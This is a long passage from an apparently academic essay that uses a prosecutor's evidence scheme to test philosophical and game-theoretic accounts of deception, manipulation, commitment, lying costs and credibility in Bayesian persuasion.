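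His 2023 work closes this gap by matching definitions of deception to kinds of decision. For a receiver who must accept or reject a proposal, one belief is more deceptive than another if it gives a higher probability to the acceptable states when the true state is unacceptable, or a lower one when the true state is acceptable. Sobel proves that this ranking matches the harm done to receivers who have a fixed gain from accepting rightly and a fixed loss from accepting wrongly. For the judge, the proposal is to convict and the acceptable state is guilt. "No alibi" leaves the probability of guilt at 0.5, while "alibi" would have left it at 0, so "no alibi" is deceptive. This seems the better classification because it depends on the question she has to decide, not on how the states are listed.

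The table shows how each account applies to an innocent defendant in three situations, assuming that the prosecutor phrases "g" and the middle message as calibrated probabilities.

| Account | "g" (guilt 0.5) | Middle message (guilt 0.2) | "No alibi" (guilt 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie (Sobel) | no | no | no |
| Deceptive or strongly deceptive (Sobel) | yes | yes | no |
| Deceptive for an accept-or-reject decision (Sobel) | yes | yes | yes |
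| Damaging (Sobel) | yes | no | yes |
| Deceptive (Skyrms) | yes | no | yes |
| Deceptive (Fallis and Lewis, original account) | yes | no | no |
| Deceptive (Eilat and Neeman) | no | no | no |
| Intentionally caused false belief | doubtful | no | doubtful |

### Could the prosecutor have sent another message?

Sobel reaches his verdicts by comparing the message sent with another that the sender could have sent. In his basic model, the sender sees the state and then chooses what to say. A committed prosecutor has to report whatever the investigation finds. Investigations of innocent defendants produce "i" four times in seven, so that message exists and the judge knows what it means. But the prosecutor could not have sent it here, because this investigation produced "g".

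The verdict stands if the definition requires only that "i" exist, but Sobel's reasons for his baseline suggest that the definition requires more. He considers it essential to any notion of deception that the sender can avoid deceiving, and he faults the prior baseline because it sometimes makes deception unavoidable. His own baseline has the same problem under full commitment, because once an innocent defendant has produced "g", the prosecutor can do nothing to make the judge's belief more accurate.

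Whether the prosecutor could report anything other than the actual result depends on what commits him to reporting it. If a law requires him to report the result, he could still break it and report "i" to the judge, who would believe him. Sobel counts a sender as deceptive if the sender could credibly reveal the truth but has too much to lose by doing so, so a legal penalty wouldn't remove this alternative. If the laboratory sends its results straight to the court, he has no alternative. The judge's belief and verdict are the same either way, so it would be strange if only one of the two arrangements deceived her.

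A sender can deceive even when chance helps determine what the receiver sees. In the model of military feints, the attacker controls only the odds of what the defender will see, yet Sobel still says that the attacker's choice deceives. But the attacker knows which front matters more when he chooses, whereas the prosecutor may not know whether the defendant is guilty, either when he designs the investigation or when he reports on it.

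When a sender has only partial information, Sobel suggests judging his honesty by what he has observed. Extending this idea to deception would mean comparing the judge's belief with the prosecutor's. If the prosecutor has seen only "g", he also thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, so his report gives the judge the same belief he holds.

A forum post, *What counts as a lie?*, defines deception in terms of the sender's knowledge. Alice deceives Bob if she expects her statement to make him more surprised by the truth as she understands it. One can measure surprise in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability he gave to what turned out to be true. A prosecutor who knows that the defendant is innocent expects "g" to raise the judge's surprise at the truth from about 0.51 bits to 1 bit, so he deceives her. A prosecutor who has seen only "g" considers guilt and innocence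 equally likely. He calculates that the judge's expected surprise would be about 1.13 bits if she kept her prior, and that "g" lowers it to 1 bit, so he does not deceive her by reporting it.

In the standard model, the prosecutor can be committed to his scheme and also ignorant of the state. He then makes no choice when "g" appears and doesn't know that it is misleading. His only decision was to adopt the scheme, and the judge knew about it.

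## Can choosing the scheme be deceptive when the receiver knows it?

The prosecutor may have no choice about any single report, but he does choose the test. If he deceives the judge, he may do so when he makes that choice, before the investigation begins.

The sender in this model could be uninformed or informed. An uninformed sender could be an investigator who orders a forensic test without knowing whether the defendant is guilty, and who learns only what the judge learns. An informed sender could be the head of a laboratory whose equipment always shows whether a defendant is guilty. He commits to a published rule under which he reports "g" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones, chosen by a random-number generator. The judge sees the same reports with the same frequencies in both cases.

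When the two senders commit, neither knows anything about the particular defendant, so neither can intend to mislead the judge about that person specifically. Both can still intend to mislead the judge about whichever innocent defendants produce "g", because people can intend to deceive without knowing whom or when. Someone who mails a fraudulent letter to a thousand addresses intends to deceive whoever believes it. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, similarly hold that a speaker who sets out to persuade a group intends to persuade each member, even those he doesn't know are there.

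When "g" appears for an innocent defendant, the laboratory head knows that it is misleading and withholds a fact that would change the verdict, while the investigator doesn't know. Cohen (2023) argues in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* that withholding information is not deceptive in itself. He cites the philosopher Thomas Carson's view that it can be deceptive if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide the information. The judge in the model expects only the information the announced rule provides. A real prosecutor, though, has legal duties of disclosure, and announcing a vaguer rule in advance would not release him from them.

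The investigator has nothing to withhold. If he could have ordered a better test and avoided it, he chose to stay ignorant, and the judge may reasonably hold that against him.

### The argument from the prosecutor's gain

The prosecutor wins 30 more convictions than he would under full disclosure, all of innocent people. The judge would have acquitted each of them if "g" had not lowered the probability she assigned to their innocence. The prosecutor therefore seems to win these cases by misleading her.

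A similar result holds for any investigation. The number of convictions equals the number of guilty defendants, minus wrongful acquittals, plus wrongful convictions. Hence

gain over full disclosure = wrongful convictions − wrongful acquittals.

Whatever the prior and the threshold, the prosecutor can get more convictions than he would under full disclosure only if the judge convicts an innocent person.

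The prosecutor's scheme produces errors by design, unlike a doctor's cheap screening test with the same false positive rate of 3/7. If someone offered each of them a free improvement that removed the false positives, the doctor would gladly accept it, but the prosecutor would refuse because he would lose half his convictions.

The argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on comparing the scheme with full disclosure. Compared with no investigation, the scheme produces 60 more convictions, half of them of guilty people whom the judge would otherwise have wrongly acquitted. Full disclosure is the right comparison if the prosecutor could have chosen it. But if the best available test has a false positive rate of 3/7, he is in the same position as the doctor, except that he welcomes the errors.

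A sender can also profit from the receiver's errors without misleading her. Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.6, so the judge convicts by default. A prosecutor who commissions no investigation then gets 100 convictions, 40 more than under full disclosure, and all 40 are of innocent people. His gain again consists entirely of her errors, but he has told her nothing and her beliefs haven't moved. The argument from his gain therefore works only if the judge would have acquitted by default. She would have in the original example, where he could win the 30 extra convictions only by moving her belief away from the truth.

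Even there, he only needs her to know that the odds are even and to be unable to tell 30 innocent people from 30 guilty ones, neither of which requires her to believe anything false.

### The reply that nothing is hidden

A defender of the prosecutor can answer that the judge knows the test and the prosecutor's motive, that her probabilities are right, and that she can ignore the report.

Suppose a shop sells 100 sealed boxes, of which 30 contain a watch and 70 a brick. The owner puts a red sticker on every box with a watch and on 30 of the boxes with bricks, and a large notice explains exactly what he has done. A customer who thinks a one-half chance of a watch is worth the price buys a stickered box and finds a brick. He has been unlucky, but it would be odd for him to complain that the owner had deceived him. If the owner took down the notice and let customers assume that a sticker meant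 a watch, the complaint would be justified.

Customers who read the notice know the whole method but not which stickered boxes contain bricks. The judge is in the same position. The scheme hides from her which of the 60 defendants are innocent, but she knows that it does. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) proposes a "sunlight test" for persuasion, which a practice fails if it can work only without the other person's understanding and consent. The scheme passes because the judge convicts based on what she knows about the prosecutor's test.

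Being open about an attempt to influence someone doesn't always make it acceptable. Cohen describes a mother who makes her daughter feel guilty about a trivial decision, even though the daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing. He also mentions placebos that help patients whose doctors have told them the pills are placebos. In these cases the influence works despite what the person knows. The judge, by contrast, finds "g" persuasive because of what she knows, so her case is harder to call manipulation.

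Her probabilities are right, which shows that the prosecutor has not misinformed her about the strength of the evidence, but he may still have misled her about a particular defendant.

This judge is free to ignore the report and would be no worse off if she did. But she can choose only between the prosecutor's investigation and none, and cannot insist on a fully revealing one. Her willingness to listen therefore shows only that she will take partial evidence rather than none. It doesn't show that she accepts his decision to withhold the rest, and she cannot consent to that decision on the defendants' behalf.

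The judge knows the scheme, so the prosecutor does not deceive her about the evidence. Her knowledge is a weaker defense against the charge that he arranged for her to misjudge some defendants. Philosophers who write about manipulation disagree about what to call such an arrangement.

### Is it manipulation instead?

Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that a person can intentionally cause false beliefs without deceiving anyone. In one example, a company colors its tranquilizers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, falsely, that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. The company has manipulated them without communicating anything false. For Cohen, deception requires the sender to communicate a falsehood that directly causes the false belief. The deceived person's judgment works normally but relies on false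 information, whereas manipulation makes the judgment itself work badly.

The prosecutor conveys nothing false, because the judge understands "g" according to the known rule, and he does not interfere with her reasoning, which is faultless. Cohen claims that anyone who creates false beliefs by communicating truths must do so by interfering with how judgment works. A prosecutor who faces a conviction threshold of 0.99 is a counterexample. His message "guilty with probability 0.99" is calibrated, but he sends it for one in every 231 innocent defendants, and even a perfect reasoner will then be almost certain that an innocent person is guilty. He causes this false belief by limiting her evidence so that the errors she cannot avoid are the ones he wants.

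Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, rejects Cohen's definition because it excludes clear cases of deception, and defends one based on evidence. His definition seems more promising for analysing the prosecutor, who persuades with evidence that sometimes misleads. But it is hard to say whether evidence can deceive someone who knows exactly how strong it is.

Fallis also denies that whether an act counts as deception or manipulation determines how bad it is. Cohen thinks deception is normally morally worse than manipulation. Fallis replies that non-deceptive manipulation is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. If Cohen were right, much of what now happens there would be a moral improvement on old-fashioned deception, which Fallis finds hard to believe.

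Other definitions of manipulation give different answers about the prosecutor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several of them:

- Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The judge knows how the prosecutor is influencing her, so he does not manipulate her.
- Michael Klenk thinks a manipulator disregards whether his method reveals reasons for the other person to do what he wants. The prosecutor can't disregard this. He calculates precisely how much reason to convict the judge needs, and gives her that much.
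- Massimo Renzo thinks a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fall short. If the judge's reasons are the facts, the prosecutor does this in 30 cases, because a defendant's innocence is a reason to acquit. If her reasons are her evidence, she responds to them perfectly.

The Encyclopedia raises the same difficulty for all accounts like Renzo's, which must specify the kind of reasons involved. How we judge the prosecutor depends entirely on which kind is specified.

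### Can rational persuasion wrong someone?

Perhaps the prosecutor wrongs the judge without deceiving or manipulating her. Mitchell and Douglas give four conditions that together are enough for rational persuasion. The persuader brings someone to adopt an attitude, he does so only by giving her reasons, she adopts it because she recognizes those reasons, and he intends all of this. The reasons must be facts that really count in favor of the attitude. The prosecutor meets these conditions, since the result "g" does favor guilt and the judge becomes willing to convict because she recognizes this.

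Mitchell and Douglas argue that such persuasion can still be wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. In one of their cases, Daphne knows that a shop is closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him only truths: it is a weekday, the shop is normally open at this hour, and the sign in the window gives these opening times. Charles concludes that the shop is open. Mitchell and Douglas call this "plausibly a kind of deception".

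Daphne's trick works only if Charles doesn't know how she picked her facts. If he knew that she would recite them whether or not the shop had closed unexpectedly, he would learn nothing from them about whether it had. The prosecutor's scheme works even though the judge knows how the evidence arose, because "g" is still 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one.

Mitchell and Douglas list five features that can make influence wrong. It may interfere with a person's autonomy, induce her to make a mistake, treat her as less than an equal, harm her, or come from someone with no standing to offer it. Inducing a mistake fits the prosecutor best, since he designed the test so that the judge would make 30 mistakes. Whether he treats her as less than an equal is arguable. He respects her reasoning enough to plan precisely around it, but he uses it as a tool for winning convictions.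 Harm fits poorly, because Mitchell and Douglas mean harm to the person influenced. The defendants suffer, but the judge expects to be no worse off than with no investigation.

Breakey defines a narrower wrong, "rational manipulation", in which a persuader who sincerely believes a thesis deliberately leaves out true evidence because he fears it would mislead the other person into rejecting the thesis, and she has no compelling reason to expect the omission. The prosecutor's scheme doesn't meet this definition. The judge knows what the scheme leaves out, much as jurors know that rules of evidence keep some facts from them. The prosecutor also has no sincere thesis, because he wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge's knowledge counts in the prosecutor's favor, but his lack of a sincere thesis hardly does. Breakey says that an argument may fall outside his definition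 and still be wrong.

McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, likewise separates whether a change of mind is rational from whether it was ethical to bring it about. He describes a historian who claims to set out the facts without spin but selects those that flatter a favorite figure. McKenna considers this clearly manipulative and "perhaps even deceptive". He thinks any deception lies in pretending to be objective, which the prosecutor doesn't do. The prosecutor's conduct may still be wrong, but it would have to be wrong because of what he uses the evidence for, since he doesn't misrepresent it.

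### Why a known scheme can change her verdict but not her expected belief

Could someone do to herself what the prosecutor does to the judge? In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow imagines a person who wants to believe that her colleagues like her, whether or not they do. She considers investigating in a way she expects to produce favorable evidence. Salow calls an inquiry biased toward a claim if the investigator expects it to increase the claim's support on average.

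An inquiry that is certain to settle the question is not biased. If the claim starts with probability x, it rises to 1 with probability x and falls to 0 with probability 1 − x, so the expected change is

x(1 − x) + (1 − x)(0 − x) = 0.

Slanting the inquiry doesn't help her either, provided she knows about the slant. She could ask a loyal friend to speak up only if the news is good, but then his silence would be bad news. Salow makes the same point about a juror who has heard a fairly compelling case for the prosecution. The juror knew the prosecution would present only incriminating facts, so she should keep an open mind if the case is no stronger than she expected.

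Salow concludes that nobody can knowingly bias her own inquiry. For a Bayesian, this is Bayes plausibility from the receiver's point of view. Under any scheme the judge knows, her expected probability of guilt after the report is 0.3, the same as before it.

The prosecutor can still shift the judge's verdicts because they don't change in proportion to her belief that the defendant is guilty. He loses nothing when that belief falls, and he wins a conviction when it reaches her threshold for convicting.

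Salow notes the same possibility for the person who wants to be liked. Suppose she cares only about reaching a probability of at least 0.9 that she is popular. She can improve her chances by inquiring until she reaches it and then stopping, even though the inquiry may be unbiased. If she starts at 0.3, an inquiry that settles the question gives her a 30 percent chance of reaching 0.9, and the best possible design gives her a chance of about 33 percent.

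It would be strange to say that she deceives herself if she gets the result she wanted, since she is exactly as confident as her evidence warrants. Yet, like the prosecutor, she chose the inquiry because she wanted that result, and she will sometimes end up confident of something false. If the prosecutor's scheme is deceptive and hers is not, the difference must be that he chooses the evidence for someone else, whose interests are not his own.

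Salow's conclusion requires people always to be able to tell what their evidence is. Some philosophers, known as externalists, deny this. They might say that seeing a red wall in good light proves that it is red, whereas someone looking at a white wall under red light has no proof either way and can't tell that she lacks it. Salow points out a strange consequence. The person who wants to be liked could ask a friend to paint a white wall red if she is popular, and otherwise to shine a red light on it. If she starts at 0.3, her probability rises to 1 if she is popular and stays at 0.3 if she isn't, for an expected value of

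0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

Salow finds this absurd and rejects the externalist account of evidence. *Updating for Externalists* keeps the account and rejects the standard rule for updating instead. This dispute doesn't affect the judge, because she can always tell "g" from "i".

### What security engineers call deception

Engineers who work on security use the same mathematics and call some of its applications deception outright. In the model of Sayin and Başar (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion with State-Dependent Quadratic Cost Measures*, the state has two parts, x and y. The sender observes both and sends a signal s according to a rule he has committed to. The receiver knows the rule and wants to estimate x as accurately as possible, so her estimate x̂ is the average value of x given s. In the example labeled "Deception", the sender wants her to perceive x as y. He therefore chooses the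 rule that minimizes

E‖y − x̂‖²,

the expected squared distance between her estimate and the value he would like her to believe. A companion example labeled "Privacy" has a sender who wants to share x while revealing as little as possible about y.

"Deception" here describes the sender's goal. It doesn't imply that the receiver misunderstands the rule or miscalculates. Sayin and Başar give "committed transparency/honesty" as a reason she might know how he crafts the signal.

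Suppose such a sender is defending two servers, one of which holds valuable files. Let x be +1 or −1, depending on which server holds them, and let y be +1 or −1, depending on which server the sender wants an intruder to think holds them. All four combinations of x and y are equally likely.

| Defender's rule | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|
| Always reveal x | 2 |
| Reveal nothing | 1 |
| Reveal x when it equals y, otherwise stay silent | 0.5 |
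| The same, but name server y in one seventh of the cases where x and y differ | 0.464 |

Most of the defender's gain comes from telling the truth when it suits him. Occasional misleading reports add a little more, even though the intruder allows for them and moves her estimate only to 0.75 or −0.75. The engineers' label applies to the last two rules, but only the last ever moves her estimate away from the truth.

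The prosecutor's usual scheme helps him only because he cares about the judge's verdicts. With this kind of goal, he would care about her estimates instead, and the scheme would hurt him. Let x be 1 for a guilty defendant and 0 for an innocent one, and suppose he wants the judge to perceive everyone as guilty, so that y is always 1. Her average estimate is fixed at 0.3, so spreading her estimates out increases their average squared distance from 1. That distance is 0.49 with no investigation, 0.55 under his usual scheme and 0.7 under full disclosure, so he would do best to commission no investigation.

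## What happens when the sender is not bound, or the receiver does not know the scheme?

If nothing binds the prosecutor to his scheme, he wins no convictions. Guo and Shmaya's argument for this holds whatever messages he uses. Suppose some message could lead the judge to convict. The prosecutor would then send only the messages most likely to get a conviction, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The judge would have to be willing to convict after every message he sends, which requires a posterior of at least 0.5 each time. This is impossible because her posteriors average to 0.3. She therefore acquits all 100 defendants, including the 30 she would have convicted on an honest report.

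The prosecutor can therefore sometimes mislead a rational judge only if something stops him from trying to in every case. Full commitment is one such restraint, but weaker ones can be enough.

### When the prosecutor can sometimes tamper

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who announces an official investigation by a laboratory but may be able to interfere with it. With probability χ, the laboratory is independent and reports what the investigation finds. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and chooses the report himself. The receiver knows χ, which measures the laboratory's credibility, but can't tell whether the sender chose the report she sees. The model is Bayesian persuasion when χ is 1 and cheap talk when χ is 0.

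If "g" leads to a conviction, the prosecutor chooses "g" whenever he can. At least a share 1 − χ of innocent defendants therefore produce "g". The judge will not convict after "g" if more than 3/7 of the innocent produce it, so he needs

1 − χ ≤ 3/7, or χ ≥ 4/7.

Above this cutoff he still gets convictions in 60 percent of cases, because he makes up for the tampering by commissioning a more accurate official test. If its false positive rate is y, innocent defendants produce "g" at an overall rate of χy + (1 − χ). Setting this equal to 3/7 gives y = 1 − 4/(7χ).

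| Credibility | False positive rate of the official test | Innocent convicted because of the test | Innocent convicted because of tampering | Total convictions per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/7 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 2/7 | 16 | 14 | 60 |
| 4/7 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a credibility of 0.5, even a perfect official test is not enough to secure a conviction. All 30 guilty defendants produce "g", and so do the 35 innocent ones whose reports the prosecutor controls. The judge's posterior after "g" is 30/65, or about 0.46, so she acquits everyone. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a sudden drop a collapse of trust, and they prove that it happens at some prior and some level of credibility whenever commitment is valuable to the sender.

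The laboratory must be more credible when the judge is stricter. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, the prosecutor can get at most one in 21 innocent defendants convicted, so the credibility cutoff rises to 20/21, or about 95 percent.

At a credibility of exactly 4/7, the judge has the same beliefs and reaches the same verdicts as under full commitment. But the official test now makes no errors, and all 30 wrongful convictions follow reports that the prosecutor falsified while knowing the defendant was innocent. It is hard to call this anything but dishonest, even though the judge allows for the falsification and her posterior of 0.5 is correct. If we define deception only by the judge's beliefs, we cannot distinguish these 30 convictions from the 30 that a published random rule would produce.

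The judge gains nothing from the weaker laboratory, since she is right in 70 cases out of 100 at every level of credibility. Other receivers can gain when credibility falls. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader wants a firm to invest, and the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, nothing if it is below 1/4, and 1 in between. With a fully credible central bank, the leader commissions a report that moves the firm's probability to either 1/4 or 3/4. The firm then invests 1.5 on average and expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank's credibility falls to 2/3, the firm would no longer invest 2 on the basis of that report, so the leader commissions a fully revealing one. Average investment falls to 4/3, but the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

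Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust. It can occur only if a fully credible sender's bad news still leaves out something useful. The prosecutor's "i" already proves innocence, so he has nothing more to reveal when the judge trusts him less.

### Making dishonesty expensive

A sender who can say anything may still be penalized for misstating probabilities. In Guo and Shmaya's model, his payoff falls by λ times the average gap between the probabilities he states and the true ones, perhaps because his reputation suffers. The receiver sees his message but not his strategy.

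Suppose the prosecutor sends "guilty with probability one half" about the usual 60 percent of defendants, and considers sending it about an extra share ε. The extra defendants are all innocent, so his average miscalibration becomes

(0.6 + ε) × [0.5 − 0.3/(0.6 + ε)] = ε/2.

This lowers his payoff by λε/2. If the judge convicts with probability c after the message, he gains cε in convictions, so he stays honest only if c is at most λ/2. When λ is 2 or more, she can convict every time, and he gets the full 60 percent conviction rate. When λ is lower, she must convict only some of the time, and she is willing to because she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. His conviction rate is then 0.3λ.

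Eilat and Neeman get the same formula by penalizing the sender for deception, as they define it. Reporting "g" when the rule prescribes "i" moves the judge's probability of guilt from 0 to 0.5, so the prosecutor's penalty is α/2, where α is the penalty per unit change in belief. His highest achievable conviction rate is again 0.3α for α up to 2, and 60 percent for larger α. Varying α therefore covers the range from cheap talk to full commitment.

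This conviction rate falls smoothly as the penalty for dishonesty shrinks, unlike the rate in the tampering model. The difference depends on the judge adjusting how often she convicts when she is indifferent. If she always convicted when indifferent, the prosecutor could win nothing with α below 1. A false report would gain him a whole conviction for a penalty of at most α, since no report can move her belief by more than 1.

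For α between 1 and 2, Eilat and Neeman describe another equilibrium that is equally good for the prosecutor and better for the judge. The incriminating report raises her belief that the defendant is guilty to 1/α, and she always convicts on it. At α = 1.5, for example, she convicts 45 of 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty, so she is right in 85 cases. At α = 1, the prosecutor discloses everything. He is more reluctant to send false reports when the evidence is stronger, because each one moves her belief further. If they play this equilibrium, the judge is better off with a prosecutor who is moderately averse to deception than with one who would never deceive her.

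The effect of penalizing dishonesty also depends on what counts as dishonest. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008), the sender is penalized for claiming a state other than the true one. As this penalty grows, he comes close to telling the whole truth. In Guo and Shmaya's model, a high penalty instead gives the sender his commitment payoff. They explain that a sender who is penalized for every false claim about the state can avoid the penalty only by revealing everything he knows, whereas their sender avoids it as long as the probabilities he states are correct.

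In the courtroom example, a heavy fine for each innocent person the prosecutor calls guilty would leave him with 30 convictions, all of them correct. Staying silent about the innocent would not help him, because he would speak up about every guilty defendant and the judge would take silence as proof of innocence. If the heavy fine were instead for miscalibration, he would get 60 convictions, half of them wrong. A rule that requires only accurate probabilities therefore does not stop his scheme, and it gives him the credibility he needs for it.

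When the penalty for lying is only moderate, people may lie routinely without misleading anyone about the strength of the evidence. Kartik's sender almost always exaggerates, and the receiver discounts what he says. If he told the truth, she would discount that too and underestimate him. Guo and Shmaya find a similar equilibrium. With λ = 1, the prosecutor could say "certainly guilty" about 60 defendants of whom half are guilty, and the judge would convict them all because she knows what he means by it. His penalty for miscalibration would equal the value of 30 convictions, so he would do no better than by stating the true probability.

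*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) replaces the cost with a test of the sender's record. The receiver compares the sender's past forecasts with what happened, and does not need a belief about the sender's strategy. This test can also produce the outcome of Bayesian persuasion.

### When only the totals are public

Sometimes outsiders can count a sender's messages but can't check how the sender assigns them. For example, universities often publish how many students get each grade. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a scheme credible if the sender can't gain by switching to another scheme that sends each message as often as the original does.

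Lin and Liu's main example has the same numbers as the prosecutor's. A dealer has 100 cars, of which 30 are good, and a buyer will buy a car only if the probability that it is good is at least 0.5. The dealer earns 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and nothing from keeping a bad one. His best scheme passes all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones, which earns him 120. But he could secretly fail every good car and pass 60 bad ones instead. The buyer would still see 60 passes and 40 fails, and the dealer would earn 150. The scheme is therefore not credible, and Lin and Liu show that no informative scheme is credible in this example.

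A school that wants employers to hire its students has no such temptation if it values placing an able student at 2 and a weak one at 1, because replacing able students with weak ones would lower its payoff from 90 to 60.

For two states and two actions, the test is whether the sender's payoffs satisfy

u(guilty, convict) + u(innocent, acquit) ≥ u(guilty, acquit) + u(innocent, convict).

With more states or actions, Lin and Liu require that no cycle of such swaps benefits the sender. The prosecutor's payoffs give 1 + 0 on the left and 0 + 1 on the right, so his scheme passes with equality. He could clear all 30 guilty defendants, incriminate 60 innocent ones and win as many convictions. The published totals would not change, but the judge would be right in only 10 cases out of 100. She can trust him only because he gains nothing by doing this. If he slightly preferred convicting innocent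 people, perhaps because some were political opponents, no informative scheme would be credible. If he slightly preferred convicting the guilty, he would strictly prefer his usual scheme to the swap.

### Repeated dealings

A receiver who faces the same sender many times can enforce such totals herself. *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies a setting where the sender never learns how the receiver acts and the receiver never learns the truth, but she can count his messages. The judge might allow 60 reports of "g" in each run of 100 cases and treat any further ones as "i". The prosecutor would gain nothing by using up his quota on the first 60 defendants. Jain proves that a sender who cares only about the receiver's action can then get his full persuasion payoff.

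Earlier work by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos found that repetition doesn't help such a sender. Jain attributes the difference to the solution concept. Jain's equilibrium requires play to be only approximately optimal, and this tolerance for error, which can be arbitrarily small, makes the quotas enforceable.

Suppose now that the truth about each defendant comes out after the verdict. This full public record creates a problem for any scheme that randomizes. The prosecutor will report "i" about an innocent person only if reporting "g" would lose him enough later convictions to cancel out the extra one. But his scheme requires "g" for three in seven innocent defendants, so he suffers these losses even when he follows it. The losses cancel out everything he gains from wrongful convictions, so his long-run average can't exceed 30 percent, the rate under full disclosure.

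Best and Quigley (2019) show that a "review aggregator" can bring the sender's average payoff arbitrarily close to what he could get with commitment. *Persuasion for the long run* likewise concludes that coarse summaries of past accuracy can support persuasion without these losses. A court that sees only how many "g" reports in a large batch were wrong can check the overall error rate without punishing the prosecutor for each error.

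A sender who cannot commit can also rely on reputation. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022), the receiver thinks the sender may be someone who always follows a fixed rule. Suppose this rule-follower reports "g" for every guilty defendant and for one in five innocent ones. A strategic prosecutor who is patient enough can imitate the rule-follower and do almost as well as if he could commit to that rule. As the share of innocent defendants reported as "g" rises toward 3/7, the prosecutor's payoff approaches the full 60 percent. But Mathevet and colleagues find that imitating a rule too close to this limit backfires unless his reputation is already extremely high.

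When his reputation is very good, the strategic sender lies with certainty and the receiver still believes him. The limit of 3/7 explains how this is possible. If the judge thinks there is a 5/7 chance that he follows the rule, and a 2/7 chance that he always reports "g", she expects innocent defendants to produce "g" at a rate of

5/7 × 1/5 + 2/7 × 1 = 3/7,

so she is still willing to convict. Once it emerges that the defendant was innocent, her probability that he follows the rule falls from 5/7 to 1/3. This restraint works only if such errors come to light, and in criminal cases many never do.

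*Marginal Reputation* (2024) extends the case for reputation to a class of persuasion problems in which the sender has a small cost of lying. That cost would also end the prosecutor's indifference between his scheme and the swap that leaves the totals unchanged.

### A scheme the judge cannot see

*On the Price of Transparency* (Li and Zhu, 2023) compares a sender's payoffs when he announces his rule and when he conceals it. The paper finds that a sender, such as the prosecutor, never gains by concealing his rule if the receiver guesses it correctly, as she must in equilibrium. In some games he loses almost all of his payoff by concealing it.

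Binding himself to a test helps the prosecutor only if the judge can see which test it is. Suppose he privately fixes the usual test and never departs from it. The judge knows that if she were willing to convict after "g", he would have done better to fix a test that always returns "g". She therefore acquits even after "g", and he loses all 60 convictions.

Secrecy can help the prosecutor if the judge overestimates how often the laboratory is independent. Suppose the official test is perfect and she thinks the laboratory is independent in 90 percent of cases, when the true figure is 40 percent. After "g", she puts the probability of guilt at 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81, and convicts. Of every 100 defendants, 70 are innocent, and the prosecutor falsifies the reports on 42 of them. She therefore convicts 72 defendants, only 30 of whom are guilty. She decides 58 of the 100 cases correctly, but would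 have decided 70 correctly if she had ignored every report and acquitted everyone.

### A judge who believes the test is perfect

The simplest mistake is to believe that "g" proves guilt. The judge then applies Bayes' theorem correctly but with the wrong likelihoods. The table compares a judge who knows the usual scheme with one who thinks the test is perfect, first when the prosecutor uses his usual test and then when he uses one that returns "g" for every defendant.

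| | Knows the usual scheme | Wrongly thinks the usual test is perfect | Wrongly thinks the test is perfect when it always says "g" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's posterior for guilt after "g" | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| True share of guilty among those with "g" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mean posterior for guilt, all defendants | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Mean posterior for innocence, innocent defendants | 0.786 | 0.571 | 0 |
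| Correct verdicts out of 100 | 70 | 70 | 30 |

Every guarantee that protected the judge depended on her knowing the scheme. Without that knowledge, her posteriors no longer average to the prior of 0.3, so the prosecutor can raise her average probability of guilt across all cases, not just her probability in some of them. When the defendant is innocent, the usual test now lowers her probability of innocence on average, from 0.7 to 0.571. The limit on misleading evidence also fails. A judge with the right likelihoods would never become certain that an innocent person was guilty, but this judge becomes certain of guilt for three in seven innocent people.

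A high threshold for conviction no longer helps the judge. If she knew the scheme and convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.99, at most 1 percent of her convictions would be wrong. But she thinks "g" proves guilt, so she convicts all 60 defendants with that result, and half of them are innocent.

Good's theorem about free information fails as well. With a threshold of 0.5 and the usual test, her mistake changes none of her verdicts. But if she considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the mistake leaves her far worse off than she would be with no investigation, because she replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions.

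The judge would find it hard to keep making this mistake if she counted the test results over many cases, but she could not detect it from a single case. A perfect test should incriminate about 30 defendants in 100. If each defendant independently had a 0.3 chance of being guilty, such a test would incriminate 60 or more less than once in a hundred million runs of 100 cases.

Mistakes about the scheme can also hurt the sender. If the judge thinks 60 percent of innocent defendants produce "g", when the true figure is 3/7 (about 43 percent), her posterior after "g" is only about 0.42 and she acquits everyone. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2022) considers a receiver who may have learned the scheme imperfectly and a sender who plans for the receiver's worst possible error. If the prosecutor fears the judge will overestimate the false positive rate by up to ten percentage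 points, he should lower the true rate to 33 percent. He then gets 53 convictions instead of 60, but is protected from losing them all.

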